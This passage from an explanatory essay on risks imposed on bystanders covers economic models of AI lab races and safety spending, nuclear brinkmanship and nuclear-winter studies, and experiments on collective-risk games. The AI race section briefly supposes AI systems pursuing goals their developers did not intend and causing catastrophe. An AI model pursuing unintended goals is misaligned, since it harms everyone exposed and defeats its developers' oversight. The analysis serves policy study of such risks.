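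In Gan's main case, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab were instead held to the same research effort, set to maximize their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. This payoff includes only the labs' own gains and losses. Including bystanders' losses would favour going even slower, though including the benefits of AI to customers could favour going faster.

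Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which bases them on judgement. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity they run) into making AI more capable, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The model's result of 69 months depends on these inputs.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to finish a month later. Waiting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that its delay removes, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces total hazard over the whole period by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and none becomes less likely to win, so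 a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough.

Gan then removes each cause of haste separately:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard acts as if the prize for speed were three times as large.

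The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and uncounted danger alone would push labs to spend more than half their compute on research, so a contest is no longer needed to explain why they spend half. The finding that the contest is the main cause therefore depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the risk.

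### Safety's share of the compute

A lab in Gan's model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research:

customers + capability + safety = 100%

At full speed, the shares of compute are 45%, 50% and 5%. Compute is rival because no chip can do two of these jobs at once, but the knowledge from safety research is not, because a lab can reuse it with every later model. A year of safety research at the 5% share reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

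Safety compute has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that when safety gets 5% of compute, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising the share from 5% to 20% makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast, and takes the other 15 percentage points from customers or capability research.

A lab can spend more compute on safety without slowing down if it takes that compute from serving customers. In Gan's model, serving customers doesn't affect a lab's payoff, so a lab free to choose would do this, but Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety. A real lab needs revenue from customers, so it might take compute from safety instead. The model therefore shows how competition affects speed, but not how much it would lead labs to neglect safety research.

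*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a more direct conflict. An actor divides its resources between safety and performance, so whatever it puts into safety reduces its chance of winning.

### Open publication, restraint by one lab and the White House Accord

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, the labs would stop racing and slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead.

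Publishing research would also change how each lab weighs the danger. When three labs work separately, a lab that speeds up by a month gets the whole benefit of finishing early but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If the labs share their findings, the same research speeds up every lab by about a third of a month, so the lab gets a third of the benefit and counts a third of the hazard. It then makes the same trade-off as the three labs would if they decided together.

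Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this. A delay would give the publishing lab a head start, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use the findings. The model also defines catastrophe as AI pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to cause harm. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators, who could show how far a lab has progressed without revealing its methods. That would avoid some of these dangers, but the labs would still be racing.

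One lab acting alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. If the other two hadn't slowed down, the chance would have been about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own reduction in risk.

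Rivals slow down in this case because they become more likely to win the prize and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. But in Gan's model, they can instead respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up if the prize is small relative to what each lab would keep anyway. So although every lab has a reason to hurry, one lab speeding up doesn't always give the others more reason to do so.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

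In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord. The accord could still reduce risk by leading labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, leaving none for customers. If they spent the same 25% on safety and followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

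Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the research produced knowledge 25% faster and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model, the labs speed up because AI has become safer, so the chance falls only to 66%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, so an auditor who persuaded a company to delay a dangerous system could reduce the risk by more than these figures suggest.

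### Whether more competitors increase the risk

In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are usually the most dangerous number. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, however, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk increases when more firms compete. Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share a fixed pool, more of it goes to speed.

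They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win, which is also how Tan's rivals reason.

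Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, more resources may improve safety when there are only a few firms, because they can then invest in both safety and speed. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry. The researchers also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first.

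Like Gan, they consider a firm that slows down on its own, but in their model a credible commitment to safety leads competitors to slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. Their model may also explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, since an industry-wide rule would relieve the pressure on each company to match its rivals' speed.

Gan's results depend on how the hazard changes when another lab joins. The main version of the model keeps the total hazard fixed for a given research effort and divides it among the labs, so each lab takes a smaller share of it into account as their number grows. Two labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs these figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. In another version, each lab brings its own fixed hazard. Labs may then do less research as their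 number grows, but the total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

| Model | What determines the danger | What another competitor changes | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | The least restrained developer | A little more power is less likely to win the prize | Falls beyond two developers if the prize is worth less than a catastrophe would cost |
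| Gan, fixed total hazard | The average across labs | Each lab counts less of the hazard it adds | Rises |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | The sum across labs | There is one more source of danger | Rises for one to five labs |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide a fixed pool of resources | More of the pool goes to speed | Rises |

Polborn's result depends on the assumption that five equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. This would be reasonable if they all built nearly the same system, so that it was safe for all of them or for none. If their accidents were independent, the result would reverse. Two developers with a 14.3% risk each would have a combined risk of 27%, while five with 11.8% each would have 47%. Real AI labs use similar methods but have separate staff, security and tests, so their risks are probably neither identical nor fully independent.

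## Nuclear weapons: bargaining with risk and simulated harm to bystanders

In the race models, developers create danger as a by-product of seeking a powerful technology, but in a nuclear crisis a government may create danger on purpose to put pressure on its opponent.

The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). It solves a credibility problem. Few opponents would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a disputed island, because the war would destroy its own country too. But the government can do something that might lead to war by accident, such as surrounding the island with armed ships.

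History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's analogy of two climbers roped together, arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the rope would pull both down. But one can move closer to the slippery edge, where either might fall, until the other gives in. A bystander country is like a third climber on the same rope who has no part in the argument.

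### When running the risk pays

Suppose state A blockades an island held by state B, and the blockade carries a 1% chance of nuclear war. If there is no war, B has a 60% chance of giving up the island. The island is worth 50 units to either state, and each would lose 1,000 units in a war. State C has no interest in the island but would also lose 1,000 units in a war.

| | Expected change from the island | Expected loss from war | Total |
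|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +29.7 | −10 | +19.7 |
| **B** | −29.7 | −10 | −39.7 |
| **C** | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| **All three** | 0 | −30 | −30 |

The island only moves from B to A, so A's gain and B's loss cancel out. The danger of war adds risk for all three states, and A bears a third of it. With 100 states like C, A would bear about 1%.

If *r* is the chance of war, *s* is the chance that B gives way, *V* is the value of the island and *L* is A's loss in a war, the blockade pays for A when

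(1 − r) × s × V > r × L

If there is a 60% chance that B gives way, A would accept up to a 2.9% chance of war. If the chance of war is 1%, A needs at least a 20% chance that B gives way. C's loss doesn't appear in the formula, so A would make the same choice however many bystanders there were.

C could still benefit if B's concession made a later war less likely, for example because B had to remove missiles from the island. Since B gives way only about 60% of the time, the concession would have to reduce the chance of a later war by about 1.7 percentage points to offset the 1% risk the blockade creates.

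B may also respond by raising the risk. If A runs a 1% risk, B answers with 2%, A goes to 3% and B to 4%, the combined chance of war is 9.7%. A may have started the crisis expecting only a 1% risk.

In a 1988 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, two states in such a crisis bargain through a series of moves. Each is unsure of the other's resolve, which is roughly how much risk it would accept before giving way. If each knew the other's limit, the less resolute state could give way at the start. Because neither knows, both may keep raising the risk to find out.

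### Military power and the risk of escalation

In the standard theory of brinkmanship, resolve decides a crisis and military strength hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, argues that this follows mostly from the assumptions of earlier models. In some real crises, leaders seem to have faced a trade-off in which using more force improved their chances of winning but made escalation more likely.

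Suppose that A could send a larger fleet, which would raise the chance that B gives way from 60% to 80%. If the larger fleet raised the chance of war to 1.5%, A's expected gain would rise from 19.7 to 24.4, so A would send it. If it raised the chance of war to 2.5%, A's expected gain would fall to 14, so A would send the smaller fleet. C is therefore safer when escalation is harder to control, because the greater danger deters A from sending the larger fleet.

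A challenger in Powell's model also uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. The model includes a version of the stability–instability paradox, the idea that states feel freer to fight smaller wars when nuclear war seems unlikely. Powell treats the nuclear balance as less stable when risk rises more steeply with the amount of power used.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can manage this trade-off if it has a limited conventional option, meaning a way to win something with ordinary weapons without reaching the level at which it expects escalation. Such an option would endanger bystanders less than a blunter threat in the same crisis. But an easier way to apply pressure could also tempt states to start more crises.

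Brinkmanship can also happen during an ordinary war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models states that fight over an asset with conventional weapons, knowing that the fighting could accidentally escalate into a nuclear exchange.

### What states can and can't keep to themselves

The island is rival because A and B can't both own it. An ally's protection is excludable because a government chooses which countries to defend. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan and suggests that uncertainty about escalation could make American threats against a Chinese attack more credible. Taiwan would be protected if this worked, but many countries outside the dispute would share the danger if it failed.

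Smoke from burning cities would spread beyond the countries that took the risk. Radioactive fallout would spread too, but the most dangerous exposure would be much more local.

In 2026, Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter simulated a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* that the northern hemisphere cooled by an average of about 1°C in the first year, and by up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The simulated climate took about six years to recover, and about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material fell in the southern hemisphere.

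That 40% produced only a low dose in distant countries. Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*, a Russian news report, gives the highest total dose there as 0.9 millisieverts, well below natural background radiation. According to the report, dangerous exposure occurred only in the conflict zone during the first 48 hours.

The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* quotes Ranjithkumar as saying that a small regional war could become a global crisis. But his team took the amount of soot from earlier work on India and Pakistan and didn't work out how much fuel could burn in Eastern Europe. So the simulation shows what 5 million tonnes of soot would do, but not whether the war would produce that much.

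### From soot to famine

When a city burns with too little oxygen, it produces soot. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the rising air carries the soot upward. Rain washes out soot in the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years. It spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the ground cools and less rain falls. Crops then ripen late or die of cold.

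In 2022, researchers linked climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would be left after nuclear wars of different sizes. In the smallest simulated war, average temperatures over cropland fell by up to 1.5°C and crop calories by 7% over the first five years. In the largest, temperatures fell by up to 14.8°C and crop calories by about 90%. Fishing couldn't make up the difference, since wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

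| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

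The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. A 15-kiloton bomb is about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Most of the simulated harm from cooling falls on countries that didn't fight. In the war between India and Pakistan that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, food calories in the second year fall by 2% in India and rise by 18.5% in Pakistan, which is warm enough for crops to survive some cooling. Calories fall by 62% in the United States, 64% in China and 83% in Russia. The simulation leaves out bomb damage to roads, farms and ports, so India and Pakistan would be much worse off than these figures show.

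The death tolls also depend on what governments do. The researchers assume that international trade in food stops, and that people eat all stored food in the first year and then eat half of the grain now fed to animals. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives no food to the rest.

For the smallest war, stopping trade matters at least as much as the soot. In the same calculations, ending trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the table, because the table's figure is based on people eating some of the grain otherwise fed to livestock. If countries shared food equally after the smallest war, there would be enough for everyone, even with livestock farming as usual.

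A government that bans food exports keeps its own citizens fed and shifts hunger to countries that rely on imports. The famine after a small war would therefore combine added risk from the war with shifted risk from the export bans. After the largest war, there would be far too little food to feed everyone, even if countries shared it.

The simulations leave out some ways of adapting, such as planting hardier crops or making food that needs no sunlight. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertilizer and damage to crops from ultraviolet light, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

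Soot also heats the stratosphere, which destroys ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even an India–Pakistan war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia alone, though far fewer deaths than the simulated famine.

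Some harm to bystanders doesn't depend on soot. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause failures in water, power and finance far from the explosions.

### The dispute over how much soot would rise

Two groups of scientists simulated the same war between India and Pakistan, with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, and reached very different conclusions. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares their assumptions. Michael Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found in 2014 that the war would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, found only small effects lasting a few years.

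Both groups used the same climate model. Mills and colleagues started with 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres, assuming that the cities would burn in firestorms, in which many fires merge into one tall column. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) instead simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. When Reisner and colleagues put 5 million tonnes at the height that Mills and colleagues had assumed, the simulated climate cooled about as much as in the earlier studies, so the two groups disagree mainly about the fires.

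Alan Robock, a climate scientist who had worked on the earlier simulations, and his colleagues made several objections in 2019:

- The Los Alamos team used data from a suburb of Atlanta, with at most 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre. A firestorm needs about 4, and Hess reports that every Indian and Pakistani city in the scenario meets this requirement.
- The simulated air was dry. In moist air, water condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher.
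- The simulation covered only 40 minutes of fire, although the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo lasted for hours.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran simulations with more fuel and agreed that its original fires had not become firestorms. It argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete, and that the soot most likely to rise does so early in a fire. It also accepted that the effect of moisture needed more research. Later simulations by other researchers found that smoke from a firestorm rises much less in dry air, so leaving out moisture probably made the Los Alamos result too reassuring.

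The concrete buildings are a better reason to expect less soot. A blast that brings down a concrete building can bury the fuel under rubble, where it smoulders for lack of oxygen. Most buildings in Hiroshima were wooden. No modern concrete city has burned after a nuclear explosion, so neither group can check its assumptions directly.

Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 heated up in sunlight, rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. This supports one step in the simulations of nuclear winter, but the fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest simulated war. Both simulations also leave out coagulation, in which soot particles stick together and could fall sooner as a result.

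In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories gain from an aggressive nuclear posture and should work with their civilian critics. That incentive is a reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are right about how a concrete city burns.

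At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about which targets a government would choose, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. The National Academies call it a paradox that policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is greatest. The committee ran no models of its own and excluded fallout, and the review doesn't estimate the cooling or the deaths from any particular war.

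The National Academies also suggest that researchers have often simulated wars that are too large. The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 used in the simulation that leaves 5.3 billion people without food. Its regional scenario uses 150, more than in the smallest India–Pakistan war in the earlier table but fewer than in the others. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the National Academies' work. According to Ross, a United Nations panel should publish its own study in 2027.

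CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, estimates that in a war that hits populated areas, explosions would kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Deaths from the collapse of agriculture, the part of the toll that falls most heavily on bystanders, could be about ten times those from explosions, but they are much harder to predict.

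### When an unanswered attack harms the attacker

If soot does rise, a country that attacked another could starve its own people, even if nobody fired back. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this argument in the 1980s, and Ross says scientists now call the result "self-assured destruction".

The 2022 food simulations allow a rough estimate of when this would begin. If Americans ate half of the grain they now feed to animals, their food supply in the second year would be almost unchanged with 16 million tonnes of soot, from 250 15-kiloton bombs. It would fall by about a third with 27 million tonnes, from 250 50-kiloton bombs. China has less grain to divert, so its supply would fall by 2% with 5 million tonnes and by 41% with 16 million.

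On these figures, a large unanswered attack would become self-destructive for the United States at somewhere between 16 and 27 million tonnes of soot, and for China at between 5 and 16 million. No single number of weapons marks the limit, because the amount of soot depends on the size of the bombs and what they set on fire. The simulated bombs also fell on South Asian cities, and attacks further north might cool northern farmland more. If the Los Alamos team is right about fires, it could take far more weapons to reach the limit.

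Self-assured destruction turns part of the externality into a private loss, because the soot would harm the attacker too. This is a reason not to attack deliberately, but it doesn't rule out brinkmanship. In the island example, doubling A's loss from war to 2,000 lowers the highest risk that A would accept from 2.9% to about 1.5%. B would also be more frightened, so a smaller risk might be enough to make it give way.

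### Deterrence as a benefit to bystanders

Defenders of nuclear weapons argue that the weapons also prevent wars. In 1946, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. Nuclear powers have since avoided large-scale wars with one another. Bystanders benefit from this peace without contributing to it, so deterrence may have a positive externality as well as a negative one.

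The net effect on bystanders is positive only if

fall in the chance of conventional war × harm from it > chance of nuclear war × harm from it

Suppose that a major conventional war would kill 5 million people in countries that weren't fighting, and that nuclear deterrence cuts the chance of such a war from 2% a year to 1%. Deterrence would then save an average of 50,000 bystanders a year. If a nuclear war would kill 250 million bystanders, deterrence is worthwhile for them only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.02% a year, or once in 5,000 years. If little soot rose and the war killed 10 million bystanders, the limit would be 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years.

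These death tolls are hypothetical, apart from the 250 million, which is close to the famine estimate for the smallest simulated war. They show that the dispute over soot affects the case for deterrence, because it changes the acceptable chance of nuclear war by a factor of 25.

We can't tell from the historical record whether the real chance is low enough. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the chance had been 1% a year, twice the higher limit, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one over those years. We also don't know how many major wars there would have been without the bomb, because trade, alliances and memories of two world wars may have helped to keep the peace.

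Experts also disagree about what happens as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Powell (2003) discusses a debate between Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz expects the weapons to make governments cautious, based on a theory of how states respond to one another, while Sagan expects accidents and mistakes, based on a theory of how organizations behave. Powell adds that the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis may be a poor guide to other nuclear rivalries.

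Deterrence can also make war more likely if each side fears that the other will strike first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether rational opponents could multiply a small danger by each reacting to the other's fear. Suppose that each side has a 1% chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus half the chance it assigns to the other attacking. Each side's chance then settles at 2%, or at 10% if each adds nine-tenths instead of half. Weapons that could survive a first strike reduce this danger, because their owner can wait without losing the ability to retaliate.

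A bystander could therefore reasonably support a country's possession of nuclear weapons but oppose its use of them in a particular crisis. If secure weapons already prevent a major war, putting them on higher alert to win an island adds danger without necessarily preventing any more wars. But possession and use aren't fully separate, because weapons that nobody would risk using wouldn't deter anyone.

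### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

During the Second World War, a few people accepted a possible risk to everyone on Earth without asking anyone outside a secret project. Physicists working on the American atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make light atoms in the sea or air fuse, releasing enough heat to keep the reaction going. Arthur Compton reportedly set his limit of about three in a million for the chance of this happening.

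With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of 6,900 lives. Americans made up about 6% of the people at risk, so about 94% of that loss would have fallen on others, including people in neutral countries. If the chance had been 1%, which Polborn suggests is a more realistic estimate given what the physicists could have known, the expected loss would have been 23 million lives.

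The scientists disagreed about the danger. Hans Bethe was convinced there was none. Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at about 10%. The precise threshold is also less well documented than it sounds, because Polborn takes it from a 1986 history by Richard Rhodes, written more than 40 years after Compton's decision.

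The risk from a wrong model, which Polborn considers the main danger, could have exceeded that threshold by itself. Suppose the physicists were 99.9% sure of their model, and there was a 1% chance of ignition if it was wrong. The total risk would then be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit, even if the risk under the model were zero.

The Germans may have had the same fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb.

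As long as Germany might also have built an atomic bomb, American restraint would not necessarily have removed the danger of igniting the atmosphere, because a German bomb would have carried the same risk. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans tested their bomb, and by then no rival was close to taking that risk.

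## Laboratory experiments on risk that falls on others

Researchers can study risk-taking by giving people small sums of money and observing how much they will risk, without having to stage a nuclear crisis to see how governments behave. The experimenter also decides who loses when a risk goes wrong, while outside a laboratory it is hard to establish who bears the loss.

### When a whole group can lose

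In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept what they had left, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost what they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they knew from the start.

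A player who gives less than a fair share of €20 makes the loss more likely for all six players, which is an example of added risk on a very small scale.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Expected money per player if everyone gives €20 | Expected money per player if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

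The failures at 10% risk are weak evidence of selfishness, because members of a group that gave nothing ended up €16 better off each, on average, than members of a group that reached the target. At 50%, the two outcomes were equal on average. Players clearly gained by reaching the target only at 90%, and half the groups still failed. This is probably because a player who gives nothing keeps €40 if the other five make up the difference by giving €24 each, so everyone has some reason to wait for the others to give.

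### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid the risk of loss, but people trying to avoid a real catastrophe usually don't know how much is enough. The developers in Polborn's race model also don't know how far they can safely loosen their restrictions.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups were almost certain to avoid disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how much damage crossing it would do. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

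Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to affect cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The ten players in each group first proposed a target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. Each player could then buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

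Cheap chips could take a group's total only to 100, so the group needed some expensive ones to reach the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the total is already in that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group.

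| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Value to the group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last chip needed | €150.50 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2 | 0% |

The chip was worth buying for the group in every row, but for a selfish player only when the range was narrower than about 16 chips. No group succeeded when the range was wider than that. As with the ten actors at the start, each player bears only a tenth of the loss. The problem is hard to see when the threshold is known, because the last chip needed saves its buyer so much. The percentages are rough because each treatment had only ten groups, but the drop from 80% to zero is too large to be explained by the small sample.

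Barrett and Dannenberg's players made a single decision, with only pledges to indicate what others would do. Hurlstone and colleagues used a game closer to Milinski's, with 240 participants in groups of six and ten rounds of payments. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Wide uncertainty again undermined cooperation. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 didn't help, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 more than doubled the share of groups that avoided disaster. With ten groups per treatment, however, that improvement wasn't statistically reliable.

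In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report a larger experiment in which uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions only when the threshold was higher. They tested 750 people in groups of five, with 25 groups in each treatment. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Groups that knew only that it was between 100 and 200 contributed less than groups that knew it was 150.

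The groups facing uncertainty also contributed more than selfish players would. If a group has paid in 100 tokens and the threshold is between 50 and 150, one more token lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This saves the player who pays it 0.18 tokens on average and saves the group as a whole 0.9. Keeping the token would be worth 0.55 on average, because the player might lose it in the disaster. Paying another token therefore helps the group but leaves the payer worse off. Selfish players would stop at a total of about 66, but contributions in the experiment fitted the best total for the group, about 119.

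An uncertain threshold makes disaster more likely even when a group cooperates fully. A group that contributes 100 tokens is safe if it knows the threshold is 100. If the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, the ideal total contribution is 119, because complete safety would cost the players more than it is worth to them. That leaves about a 31% chance of disaster. A group's failure to avoid disaster therefore doesn't prove that its members were selfish.

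Warnings in this experiment were also bad news. Halfway through, some groups that had been told the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens learned that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more in the second half, but their total was not reliably higher than that of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. A group that had contributed 60 tokens in the first half needed another 95 to be certain of safety and could contribute at most 100 in the remaining five rounds, so its members had almost no room to hold back.

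### Who pays for everyone's safety

A group can reach its target while some members carry most of the cost. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which, for the first three of ten rounds, a computer made three of the six players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. Once the players could choose, those who had kept their money still paid much less than the others. But if players could announce how much they planned to give, groups avoided disaster far more often, because the richer players could promise to make up for the poorer ones and the poorer ones believed them.

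*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of Milinski's 90% game in which players began with randomly assigned amounts from €20 to €60. The players divided the effort unfairly. In such cases, the danger to the group can stay the same while the cost of preventing it shifts from one player to another.

Promises were less dependable when the threshold was uncertain. In several of these experiments, players proposed, pledged and paid about the same amounts when they knew the threshold. When they didn't know it, they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

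### A race in which only the winner can lose

In all these games, one player's choice endangers the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) removed that feature in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited strangers online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

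Players also earned units worth 2p each in every round. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize.

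Unsafe choices built up a risk of a personal setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was

maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

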